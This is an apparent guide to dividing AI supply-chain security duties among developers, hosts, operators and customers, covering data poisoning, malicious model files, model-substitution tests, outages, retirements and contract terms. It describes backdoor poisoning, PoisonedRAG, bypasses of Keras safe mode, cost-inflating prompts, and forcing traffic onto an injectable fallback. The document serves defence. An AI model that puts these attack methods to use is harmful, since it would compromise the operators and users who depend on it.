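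These experiments are strong evidence that dilution doesn't protect large models, but much weaker evidence that someone could take over a commercial product with 250 web pages. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and an attacker might need more documents to teach a model something complicated, such as misusing a tool in particular circumstances. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The team also didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the safety training that commercial models go through, and earlier studies disagree on this.

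Still, a developer's promise to keep unverified data below some small percentage offers very little protection. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.01 per cent could hold about 15,000 poisoned documents of the size used in the experiment. Customers should instead ask who could add or change documents, and who checked them.

Outsiders wrote many of the claims letters the insurer uses for fine-tuning. But a claimant controls only the letter, while the attacker in the experiment controlled both the request and the model's answer. The greater risk probably comes from the staff or contractors who write the example answers, so the insurer should know who wrote each answer.

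An attacker needs even fewer poisoned texts to corrupt a retrieval store. Zhou and colleagues cite an attack called PoisonedRAG, which placed five malicious texts per target question in a collection of millions of documents and produced the attacker's answer about 90 per cent of the time. Five false service bulletins might be enough to mislead an aircraft maintenance firm's AI assistant about one repair.

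### What provenance records can do

ETSI wants developers to record where and when they obtained public data so that they can tell whether a reported attack affected their datasets. Suppose a researcher reports in June that somebody bought a recipe website on 3 March and filled it with poisoned pages. A developer that downloaded the site in February can rule out that attack, but a copy downloaded in April may contain poisoned pages. ETSI also requires a record of how the developer used the data, which helps identify the affected models and any checkpoint saved before training on the poisoned pages.

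The minimum record that ETSI recommends doesn't prevent poisoning, because a developer can accurately record the address and date of a poisoned page. The record helps only after somebody discovers the attack, and even then an address and a date don't show what the page contained at the time. A hash of the downloaded text would let the developer confirm a match with a known poisoned page, but the minimum record doesn't include one.

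M3AAWG's *AI Model Lifecycle Security Best Common Practices* (2025), from an industry group that works against online abuse, is stricter on this point. It calls for a hash on all training data and recommends a separate signature on each part that comes from a different source. (NIST's draft controls for AI so far only name integrity and provenance as candidates.)

ETSI also requires the parties that check and clean data to do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback. This is sensible because the feedback is new training data from strangers. But none of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues examined was designed to stop an attacker in the supply chain. A developer can reasonably promise to check its data and keep good records, but it can't honestly promise that the data is clean.

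### Model files that run programs

A model file can be dangerous even if the model inside it works perfectly. Some file formats store the model's weights together with the description of its structure that a computer needs to run it. One of them, Python's pickle format, stores instructions that the computer follows to rebuild the model. An attacker can add an instruction to install malware or open a command line. That instruction runs as soon as somebody loads the file, usually with that person's access rights, so at the insurer it could copy the claims letters.

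*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who found 91 malicious models while monitoring Hugging Face for three months. The paper examines how five popular machine learning frameworks and five hubs handle shared models. Formats that hold only weights are safer, but the user still has to get the code for the model's structure from somewhere, and that code could also be malicious.

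The team focused on two tools that store complete models in a supposedly secure form. Keras, a framework for building neural networks, has a setting called "safe_mode". Skops is a library for sharing models built with scikit-learn, another framework. Both describe a model's structure in JSON, a text format for data, which seems to avoid the dangers of pickle. The team found six previously unknown flaws in the two tools, and each let an attacker run arbitrary code.

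In one attack on Keras, the JSON file listed a Python function for running system commands as if it were a layer of the model, and Keras ran it. Keras's maintainers then restricted which functions a file could name, but the researchers used a permitted function within Keras to switch off safe mode. They also found that Keras ignored safe mode without warning when it loaded files in an older format. Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode, because "models are code".

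The maintainers have fixed all six flaws, but many users are slow to upgrade. After the first fix came out, Keras versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer ones.

Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploaded models. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their attacks there, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labeled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. One scanner missed a malicious pickle file because its name ended in ".skops", although two others caught it. The hub also labeled some harmless Keras models "Unsafe".

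The team also surveyed 62 people and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. On a scale of 1 to 10, their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model was 4.5 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. With safe mode on, the number who worried about hostile code fell from 44 to 8. Thirty-nine said that a hub with security scanners would make them more comfortable. The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and direct contacts, so the exact figures may not hold for practitioners in general. But the difference safe mode made to the answers is large, and the researchers had defeated safe mode in three ways.

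The operator should be accountable for loading a model safely, because it chooses the file, the software and the machine. It can open unfamiliar models on an isolated computer that holds no customer data. The hub should be accountable for what its labels mean. If no scanner can read a file's format, the hub should label the file "not scanned".

### What hashes and signatures prove

An operator that downloads Apertus from a hub can check that the file is intact by computing its cryptographic hash and comparing it with the one on the developer's own website, because nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. If the operator takes both the file and the hash from the hub, a match proves much less, since an attacker who controls the hub can replace both.

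A digital signature solves that problem. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Sigstore, a system for signing software, links signatures to verified identities and records them in a public log, so a developer that watches the log can notice a signature it didn't make.

Checking a file only when it arrives misses any later change on the operator's own disks. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, and recommends checking a model every time it loads. But ordinary hashing processes a file in sequence, which is slow. It took up to 26 seconds for a model with 1.6 billion weights. At that rate, 70 billion weights in the same format would take about 19 minutes.

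Sentry checks a model's weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. It divides the weights into blocks, hashes many blocks at once, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. Because Sentry checks the copy already in the GPU's memory, an attacker can't escape detection by altering the file between the check and the loading. Its fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary method, though the test models were much smaller than Apertus.

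Sentry can also produce a hash for each layer. If the insurer fine-tunes only some of Apertus's layers, it can prove that the rest still match the published model.

Datasets are harder to check because developers shuffle them during training. Sentry hashes each item and adds up the hashes, which gives the same total in any order. It keeps a separate total for each supplier, so a developer can see whose data has changed. But the total is complete only after a full pass through the dataset. If it is wrong, the model has already trained on the altered data, and the developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint.

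Gan and Ghodsi assume that the people who sign and check the files are secure. That leaves out a developer who unknowingly signs a poisoned model, which then carries a signature as valid as a clean model's.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash that matches the developer's website | The file is the one listed there | That the website is genuine |
| Valid signature | Someone with the developer's key signed this exact file | That the training data was clean, the file is safe to load, or nobody stole the key |
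| Valid signature each time the model loads | The operator's own copy is still unchanged | The same three things |
| Signed list of training-data hashes | Which data the developer says it used | That the list is complete or the data clean |
| Clean malware scan | The scanner found no threat it recognises | That the file contains no new threat or unsupported format |

A signature still helps in a dispute, because a developer that signed a poisoned file can't easily blame the hub for swapping it. M3AAWG says that every machine running a model must verify the signature on its weights, but it only recommends that developers sign them, so operators may have no signature to check. A customer that wants signed weights should make them a condition of the purchase.

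Operators also have to test the model itself. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, according to research that Zhou and colleagues cite. The insurer should therefore test its own version, even if the evidence for the original is good.

### Checking which model answers

A customer that reaches a model through an API never receives the file, so it has nothing to hash. It needs service integrity, which Zhou and colleagues define with two conditions. Let M\* be the model in the contract and S the service that actually answers. For every request x,

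D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

In the first condition, S(x) and M\*(x) stand for all the answers that each could give, with their probabilities. D measures the difference between them, using a measure the parties agree on in the contract. The allowance ε is included because the same model can behave slightly differently on different hardware. The second condition requires the bill, c, to equal the published price, π, for the tokens the service really used, τ.

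Since a language model may answer the same question differently each time, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers to detect a substitution. The test works like this:

1. Send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collect several answers from each.
2. Score how alike two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
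3. Calculate the average score among the trusted answers, plus the average among the service's answers, minus twice the average between the two groups.
4. Shuffle the answers between the groups many times and repeat the calculation. If the original result is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the service probably isn't running the same model in the same way.

If both groups come from the same model, answers should be as similar between the groups as within them, so the result in step 3 should be close to zero. For example, if answers within the two groups share an average of 12 and 14 matching characters, and answers from different groups share an average of 13, the result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 13 = 0. If answers from different groups share an average of only 10, the result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6.

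In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The changes it had to detect included watermarks and quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money. The test was much weaker at detecting one mild and common form of quantisation.

Repeating the test makes a customer more likely to detect a change, but also more likely to raise a false alarm. If the tests were independent, three of them would miss a typical change only about 1 per cent of the time, but would produce at least one false alarm about an honest provider 14 per cent of the time. After a single failure, the customer should ask the provider for an explanation.

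### What audits of real services found

Gao and colleagues used a stricter version of the test in the 2024 audit of Llama endpoints mentioned earlier. Of the 11 endpoints, out of 31, that differed from Meta's weights, Perplexity had four, Amazon three, Groq two, and Fireworks and Replicate one each. The other four companies had none. They included Together, which Liang co-founded. Gao and colleagues disclose the connection and say that Together did not see the results before publication.

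Each audit cost less than $1, so price is no reason to skip it. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. But the test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, which could be quantisation, a wrong setting or a deliberate substitution. It also doesn't show that the answers were worse, and differences in the test correlated only moderately with differences in coding accuracy.

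Unofficial resellers seem to be a bigger risk. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which sell access to closed models without documenting how they get it. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. The team tested 24 endpoints from three popular services with LLMmap, the tool that can identify the model behind a chatbot. Eleven failed, and three more gave answers unusually far from the official model's. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official API but about 37 per cent through the resellers, so a health insurer using a reseller's version could do real damage.

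These results don't cover the other 14 services. A fingerprint that matches a different model is strong evidence of substitution, but not proof. A pass is weak evidence that a service runs the model it advertises, because the service could switch models the next day. Zhang and colleagues also found that individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services have since closed, so customers of such services may have nobody to hold accountable.

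Customers of closed models have no trusted copy of the weights. They can compare a reseller's answers with those of the official API, or the official API's current answers with its earlier ones, but the second comparison shows only that something has changed. ETSI recommends that developers offer versioned APIs, so that customers can stay on a known version, and log changes to system prompts and settings, which can alter answers even when the weights stay the same. Both measures help explain a failed test.

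Model equality testing can't show whether a customer has been billed correctly. Providers of reasoning models charge for hidden tokens, which often outnumber the tokens in the answer by more than ten to one. Overcounting them by 10 per cent could therefore cost the customer more than the visible answer does.

Providers could supply better evidence. Zhou and colleagues describe zkLLM, which produces a mathematical proof that a particular model gave an answer. It works for models with up to 13 billion weights, but one proof can take almost 15 minutes. Another method, CoIn, checks the number of hidden tokens. It detected up to 94.7 per cent of the cheating in its tests, but it can't confirm which model produced the tokens. Customers can use either method only if the provider cooperates.

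Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and laws, including those from OWASP, NIST, the EU and China. Several address malicious model files, but none gives customers a way to check which model answered them or whether the token count on the bill is right. None requires providers to cooperate with such checks either, so a customer that wants this evidence has to negotiate for it. A small customer may have little bargaining power, but it can run its own tests and choose a provider that passes them.

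### Who answers for integrity at each stage

| Stage | Accountable party | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Data at source | Publisher of the dataset | Publish a hash of each item, and delay or randomise snapshots of pages that anyone can edit |
| Training set | Developer that trains or fine-tunes the model | Verify the hashes, record each item's source, date and hash, and repeat the checks when new feedback arrives |
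| Retrieval store | Operator that controls the store | Limit who can add documents, and log every change |
| Finished model file | Developer that releases it | Test the model, sign the weights, and list the hashes of the training data |
| Hub | Hub, for its scans and labels | Scan uploads, and state which formats the scanners can't read |
| Loaded model | Operator that runs it | Verify the developer's signature at each load, open new files in isolation, and repeat the evaluations |
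| Model served through an API | Provider, or the reseller that sends the bill | Let customers test for substitution, and supply proof of the model and token count where the technology allows |

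## Keeping models and data available

The insurer's claims assistant can stop working because a host or developer has an outage, resource-intensive queries have used up its capacity or budget, someone has lost or corrupted data, or a supplier has withdrawn the model. Staff may see the same error message each time, but different parties can prevent each problem.

| Loss of availability | Accountable party | Who usually bears the cost |
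|---|---|---|
| Outage of one service | Supplier of that service | Operator and its users |
| Downtime of the whole application | Operator, or the supplier of a finished application | Operator and its users |
| Costly queries | API provider for offering limits, operator for setting them | Whoever pays for the tokens |
| Lost or corrupted data | Custodian for datasets, developer for checkpoints, operator for its retrieval store | Whoever has to repeat the work |
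| Retirement or cut-off | Supplier for giving notice, operator for having a replacement | Operator and its customers |

### How downtime adds up

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a service that is available 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for 43.2 of them. If an application needs three services at once and they fail independently, its availability is the product of theirs:

A = a₁ × a₂ × a₃

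With three services at 99.9 per cent, A = 0.999³ ≈ 0.9970, which allows about 130 minutes of downtime a month.

Suppose an insurer's claims assistant runs on a host with 99.9 per cent availability and sends requests through a gateway at 99.9 per cent to a model at 99.5 per cent. The combined availability is about 99.3 per cent, which allows 302 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the claims department can tolerate only 43 minutes, downtime can exceed that limit by 259 minutes even when every supplier keeps its promise.

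The operator should be responsible for that gap, because it chose the services and only it knows how much downtime its staff can work around. The supplier of a finished application chose the services itself, so it should promise an availability figure for the whole application, including the model.

An operator can reduce downtime with a fallback, a second model or service that takes over when the first one fails. If two models are each available 99.5 per cent of the time and fail independently, both are down for only about one minute a month. If the fallback is down for a tenth of the time the main model is down, that rises to about 22 minutes. A fallback model does not reduce downtime from the host and the gateway, which would still cause 86 minutes a month if the model never failed.

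### What the large providers promise

| Service | Monthly uptime | Downtime allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 99.9% in each region | 43 minutes |
| OpenAI API, Scale Tier | 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| Gemini API on Google Cloud | 99.5% | 3 hours 36 minutes |
| The same API, for certain short-lived models | 95% | 36 hours |
| Claude API, standard tier | Best effort | No limit |

These promises come with conditions. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* is for enterprises that buy capacity in advance for at least 30 days at a time. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes a Priority Tier that targets 99.5 per cent uptime, but Anthropic no longer sells this tier, which excludes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

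Terms can also change quickly. The 95 per cent exception appears in the June 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*. Six weeks earlier, Google Cloud promised 99.5 per cent without that exception in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*.

The definition of downtime matters as much as the uptime percentage. Google Cloud counts as downtime only periods of at least five minutes in which more than 5 per cent of valid requests fail with a server error. A service that failed 4 per cent of requests all month would therefore have 100 per cent uptime.

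AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) counts any five-minute interval in which the customer sends no requests as fully available. If the insurer uses Bedrock for eight hours on each of 22 working days and the service fails for 40 minutes one morning, the insurer loses 0.38 per cent of its working time, but AWS still meets its 99.9 per cent target. The rule also disadvantages customers who prepare well, because once they move all their traffic to a fallback, the rest of the outage doesn't count.

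Actual availability can be lower than any of these targets. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that the Claude API was available about 99.05 per cent of the time over 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. With that model in it, the insurer's chain would be down for more than eight hours a month. Published figures are also averages, and OpenAI's status notice *gpt-4o-mini high error rate* (2026) warns that an individual customer's availability may differ by model, feature and subscription. Operators should therefore measure their own availability.

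### Two outages in 2026

On 3 September 2026, three major developers had overlapping outages. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Anthropic's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, OpenAI's errors began at 14:43, and all three had recovered by 17:07. Grok was down for 217 minutes, one minute more than a 99.5 per cent availability target allows in a 30-day month.

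OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) lists Gemini among the affected services, but eWeek reports that Google had not confirmed a widespread outage at the time. OpenAI blamed its outage on a routing error. CircleID found no evidence of a shared cloud or network failure, so the overlap may have been a coincidence. Either way, an operator that used one of these companies as a fallback for another could have lost both.

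Customers would have borne nearly all the losses from the interrupted work. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* quotes a warning that even short interruptions can have "cascading impacts across multiple teams". Customers on Anthropic's standard tier had no uptime target to enforce, and providers that do promise one usually compensate customers for missing it with a credit against future bills.

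A smaller incident on 23 November shows the weakness of relying on a fallback model from the same supplier. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records 78 minutes of errors, nearly twice what a 99.9 per cent availability target allows in a month. Only some users reported problems, but the errors affected Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 at the same time, so switching from one Claude model to another might not have helped.

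### Queries designed to be expensive

An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a service with requests. A language model is also vulnerable to a few requests that each take a lot of computing. Normally a model ends its answer by producing a special token. Zhou and colleagues describe Engorgio prompts, which suppress this token so that the model keeps writing until it reaches its length limit.

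An attacker can slow a model without being a user, by planting text that the model retrieves. In an attack called OverThink, decoy puzzles in retrieved text slowed reasoning models by up to 18 times on one set of questions and 46 times on another. A decoy in one claims letter affects only the requests that include that letter, but a decoy in a document that the assistant always retrieves affects every request. If the assistant answers 1,000 questions a day at €0.02 each, and the cost rises in proportion to the slowdown, a 46-fold slowdown on every question would raise the daily bill from €20 to €920.

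The rate limits that ETSI suggests for APIs don't stop this attack, because the number of requests stays normal. The operator also needs a limit on the tokens in each answer, including hidden reasoning, and a budget for each user. A single budget for the whole application is risky, because an attacker who runs up costs can exhaust it and cause an outage.

The operator should set these limits because it knows what normal use looks like. The provider has to make them available, but it has little incentive to because it gets paid for the wasted tokens. The operator also can't count on the provider's uptime guarantee. Google Cloud's, for example, excludes errors caused by quotas, so if an attacker exhausts the insurer's quota, the refused requests don't count as downtime.

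None of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues examined targets availability and cost, and only five of the 120 studies in their sample address them. They ran extra searches on the topic, which makes the result more convincing. But they stopped searching in June 2026, collected recent work less completely, and describe their counts for little-studied areas as lower bounds. They also left out general cloud security, so their sample wouldn't include ordinary protection against floods of traffic. Defences against costly queries may therefore exist, but an operator shouldn't assume that its provider has a tested one.

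### Lost data and damaged checkpoints

The uptime promises above concern failed requests. They don't oblige anyone to restore a dataset that an employee has deleted or an attacker has encrypted.

The developer decides how often a training run saves a checkpoint. If it saves one every four hours, a crash destroys two hours of work on average. Saving more often reduces that loss but doesn't help with corruption that nobody notices. A developer that keeps only the last three checkpoints has nothing older than 12 hours, so if it discovers after a day that someone altered the data, all three may be damaged. It should also keep some older checkpoints, under an account the training job can't write to.

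Backups put confidentiality at risk because each one is another copy that someone could steal. The custodian of a dataset and the developer of a model should each decide how many backups to keep and when to delete them. When the law requires the deletion of one of the insurer's claims letters, the custodian should delete it from the backups too.

### When a supplier retires a model

Developers retire hosted models to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. Requests to a retired model fail. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November. Most of its current models have an earliest retirement date one year after release, so an operator should plan to change models about once a year.

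| Supplier | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days |
| OpenAI, generally available models | At least 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | At least 3 months |
| Google Cloud | Sets a date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access one month before it |
| DigitalOcean, a host | 14 days |

OpenAI can shorten its notice for safety or compliance reasons. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* has a separate provision for commercial models from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If the insurer needs six weeks to test a replacement, 60 days' notice is enough, but not 14. The applicable terms depend on which platform the operator uses. Amazon Bedrock, for example, sets its own retirement dates for Claude models.

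When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, downstream companies had to do much of the work of switching to other models. Make, which sells a tool for connecting applications into automated workflows, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using either model would fail, and named a replacement for each. The customers still had to find the affected workflows, switch the models and check the results.

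A company that uses a model through a finished application can lose access to it while developers can still use it through an API. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed several models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and it remained available through the API.

Some services let an operator request "the latest version" instead of naming a model. Google Cloud calls this an auto-updated alias. It keeps requests from failing when a model is retired, but the operator may be running a model it has never tested. Requesting a fixed version and putting its retirement date in the calendar is safer.

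A replacement model can also break the software around it. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that change "temperature", a setting that controls how much answers vary. An operator that relied on this setting with Sonnet 4.5 would get errors from the recommended replacement until it rewrote its requests. Operators may also depend on fine-tuning. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI will restrict customers' ability to start fine-tuning jobs, so a company that customised a model this way may be unable to do the same with its successor. The company should at least keep its own copy of the fine-tuning data.

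Planned retirements are easier to prepare for than a sudden loss of access. AWS's uptime commitment doesn't cover periods when it suspends a customer under its agreement, or failures in which underlying software leaves a model inoperable. A supplier might suspend the insurer by mistake, for example because the insurer's traffic resembles distillation. A notice period wouldn't help then, so the insurer needs a fallback from another supplier.

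### Recovery plans and tested fallbacks

ETSI requires operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems. Both developers and operators must also create, test and maintain a recovery plan for the AI system itself. Operators should be able to restore a known good state. For the insurer, this means a model version, system prompt, settings, tool permissions and retrieval store that it has tested together. With a hosted model, the insurer can save everything except the model, so it can't restore that state once the supplier retires that version.

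The fallback needs its own security tests, because the main model's results don't apply to it. A system prompt that keeps one model from revealing a claimant's details may fail with another, and the fallback may be easier to hijack through prompt injection. An attacker who knows this could flood the main service to force a switch to the fallback. The fallback's tool permissions should therefore be at least as strict as the main model's.

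The duty to repeat evaluations of released models also applies to a fallback model. ETSI also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version for security testing and help operators evaluate it, for instance by giving them preview access. The operator has to test again after each update to the main model or the fallback.

ETSI also requires operators to tell users before updating a model. Nobody has time for that during an outage, so the insurer should tell staff in advance which model may take over. If the fallback model comes from another provider, that provider will also receive claims letters, and the insurer has to agree terms for that data before an outage.

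Testing should include a full switch to the fallback at normal traffic levels, because in a real outage the fallback would take on all the traffic within minutes, possibly while other companies are switching too. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, which covers a faster and more expensive way to use its API, advises customers to move traffic between models over a few hours. If a customer's traffic rises too quickly while the service is under strain, OpenAI may move some requests to standard processing.

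Reserving capacity helps only up to the amount reserved. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) explains that extra requests overflow to the ordinary tier. For many tasks, queuing the work for a few people to handle is a cheaper fallback. Claims letters, for example, can usually wait an afternoon, provided enough staff still know how to handle them.

### When the operator holds the weights

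An insurer that runs its own copy of Apertus doesn't have to worry about the model being retired, because nobody can withdraw a file it has already downloaded. If its host stops supporting the model at 14 days' notice, the insurer can move the same weights to another host, but it still has to move and retest the software around them. It should keep its own backup of the weights and their hashes, since a hub could remove the original.

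In return, the insurer takes over most of the work of keeping the model running. A single machine with 99 per cent availability is down for about seven hours a month. Two such machines are both down for only about four minutes a month, if they fail independently and either can handle the full load. Hosts also rely on redundancy. Google Cloud's *Gemini Platform Service Level Agreement (SLA)* promises at least 99.5 per cent availability for a customer's own model only if the customer deploys it on two or more nodes.

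An operator that owns its machines pays no fee per token, but its capacity is fixed, so one extremely long answer delays everyone else's. The insurer still needs to limit the length of answers, and it has to build those limits into its own serving software.

An open-weight model can also serve as the fallback for a hosted model. It is less likely to fail at the same time as the developer's API, as long as the insurer runs it on a different host. The insurer has to pay for machines that are idle most of the month, or accept a delay while it starts them. It also has to keep testing a model that its staff rarely use.

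## Writing the division down and checking that it works

Once the parties have agreed who is accountable for each duty, they need a written version that someone can use during an incident. It consists of a matrix that names one accountable party for each asset and security property, and contract terms that give that party a reason to do the work. CoSAI offers tables as a starting point for the matrix, but leaves remedies to the contracts.

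Suppose a hospital group wants a tool that drafts discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. It fine-tunes a commercial language model on 200,000 old letters. A software firm builds and runs the tool, and holds the account with a cloud platform. The platform stores the uploaded letters, runs the fine-tuning job and serves the finished model. Another company developed the original model and licenses it to the platform. A hospital doctor approves every draft before it goes out.

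### The matrix

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in the hospital's own records | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Letters and fine-tuned weights stored on the platform | Platform | Platform | Platform |
| Original model | Platform | Developer | Developer |
| Fine-tuned model's answers | Hospital | Platform | Platform |
| Drafting tool, with its prompts and permissions | Software firm | Software firm | Software firm |
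| Tool's logs | Software firm | Software firm | Software firm |
| Platform's logs | Platform | Platform | Platform |

The fine-tuned model's answers and its stored weights have separate rows because different parties control them. The platform can stop a thief from copying the weights file, but only the hospital could have removed names and duplicate letters before the upload, so the hospital is accountable if the model repeats a patient's details. The platform is accountable for serving the version the hospital approved because only the platform can change the serving software. The logs need two rows because two companies keep them.

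The developer's two cells are the weakest part of this matrix because the hospital has no contract with the developer, even though the developer is the right party to test the original model and give notice before retiring it. The matrix should also record which contract backs each cell. For the developer's cells, the software firm can promise to pass on any test results and notices it gets from the platform.

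Each cell also needs a named person and a deputy, evidence that the work was done, and the date somebody last checked that evidence. ETSI recommends that contracts with end-users state how developers and operators will help them during an incident. The hospital should keep a copy of the matrix and its phone numbers outside the platform, because it may need them when the platform is down.

### The terms that go with the matrix

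The hospital's contract with the software firm should cover five subjects, and the firm needs matching terms from the platform.

- Permitted uses: the suppliers may use the letters only to fine-tune this model for this tool. The contract also has to state whether their staff may read letters to fix a fault.
- Notice periods: these run to hours for a breach, and to weeks for a change of model, subcontractor or price.
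- Audit rights: the hospital needs to know which reports it will get, when it can send its own auditor, and whether it can see what the platform gives the firm.
- Remedies: these might include restoring the old model, retraining, a refund, compensation or the right to leave.
- Return or deletion: this should cover the letters, logs, fine-tuned weights and checkpoints, with written confirmation.

### What two large providers accept and exclude

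Anthropic and OpenAI both publish standard terms for business customers. The table below draws on Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) and *Commercial Terms of Service*, and on OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025, in force since January 2026) and *Services Agreement* (May 2025 version).

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' content | Not allowed | Only if the customer explicitly agrees |
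| Notice of a personal data breach | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours | Without undue delay, with no limit in hours |
| Audit by the customer | Once in 12 months at the customer's expense, or sooner if there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires it | Once a year at the customer's expense, though OpenAI may offer a summary of its audit reports instead where the law allows |
| New subcontractor for personal data | 15 days to object | 30 days to object |
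| Deletion after the contract ends | Within 30 days, except for legal duties, disputes and combating misuse | Within 30 days, except for legal duties, abusive content or a different written agreement |
| Warranty | None; the service comes "as is" | The service matches its documentation in all material respects |
| Usual limit on compensation | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

Neither set of standard terms suits a hospital. Anthropic lists "None" under "special categories of personal data", a legal group that includes health records. OpenAI doesn't intend customers to send sensitive data, though it allows for some appearing unexpectedly in free text. Its services agreement also bars customers from processing protected health information, a category in US law, unless they have signed a healthcare addendum. OpenAI's *Service Terms* apply such an addendum to ChatGPT for Healthcare. A hospital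 should get the description of its data corrected in writing before it uploads any letters.

On a plain reading, the deletion clauses don't cover fine-tuned weights, although these can contain passages from the letters. Anthropic promises to delete data "submitted through the Services", and OpenAI promises to delete the customer's inputs and outputs. The hospital should name fine-tuned weights in its own deletion clause.

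Compensation is small compared with the possible harm. If a customer in the hospital's position had paid €60,000 in the past year, the usual limit would be 30 cents for each of the 200,000 letters. Anthropic also excludes compensation for lost data. OpenAI is somewhat more generous, because customers can claim indirect losses if it didn't follow the security measures it promised, but those losses still count towards the limit.

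The limit doesn't apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from outside claims. These mostly favour the provider. Both companies will defend a customer against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, but the customer has to defend the provider against claims about the data the customer sent. If patients sued Anthropic over the contents of their letters, the hospital could have to pay without limit, except to the extent that Anthropic had broken the law or the contract.

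Customers also have little time to react. If an update materially reduces what a service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave. Few hospitals could test a medical tool in that time. Anthropic can end the whole contract for convenience with 30 days' notice, half the notice it promises before retiring a model. Anthropic can also suspend the service if one of its vendors cuts it off, and it accepts no liability for a customer's losses from a suspension.

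A negotiated contract can change these terms, and a hospital group has more bargaining power than a small clinic. The group should probably negotiate the description of the data, breach notice and deletion of the weights before the compensation limit, because a higher limit helps only after harm has happened.

### Which company's terms apply

The terms that apply to the hospital also depend on which supplier it buys from. According to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*, a customer that uses Claude through another company's platform is subject to that platform's terms. Such a customer can't rely on Anthropic's 48-hour promise.

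Terms can differ between models in the same catalogue. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists AI21 Labs as the seller of its own models, under its own licence. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models, with additional terms. If the software firm switches the hospital's tool from one model to another, it may therefore be contracting with a different seller on the same platform.

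*Addendum Claude*, a contract from the software company BRYTER, shows how long the chain can get. It adds Anthropic to the subcontractors that process BRYTER's customers' data, and limits Anthropic to answering prompts. Customers reach Claude through Microsoft Foundry, and BRYTER states that Microsoft only provides the infrastructure and doesn't process the content of prompts and answers. A hospital offered the same arrangement should ask for evidence of this, because a service that relays prompts can often read them.

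### Five types of evidence

A signed contract shows only what the parties promised. CoSAI distinguishes five types of evidence that they kept those promises. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) suggest checks that fit each type.

| Type | Example | What an auditor should check | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Security policy | Who approved it, when they last reviewed it, and whether staff had training | That anyone follows it |
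| Technical | Model documentation, list of software components | Whether developers sign weights and checkpoints and keep track of versions | That the system in use matches the documents |
| Operational | Access logs | Whether logs cover all API activity and somebody regularly reviews them | Events that the system didn't record |
| Assessment | Results of a simulated attack | Whether the developer fixed the flaws and tested again | Resistance to attacks that nobody tried |
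| Attestation | Outside auditor's report | Whether it covers training, data pipelines and deployment | Anything outside its scope or period |

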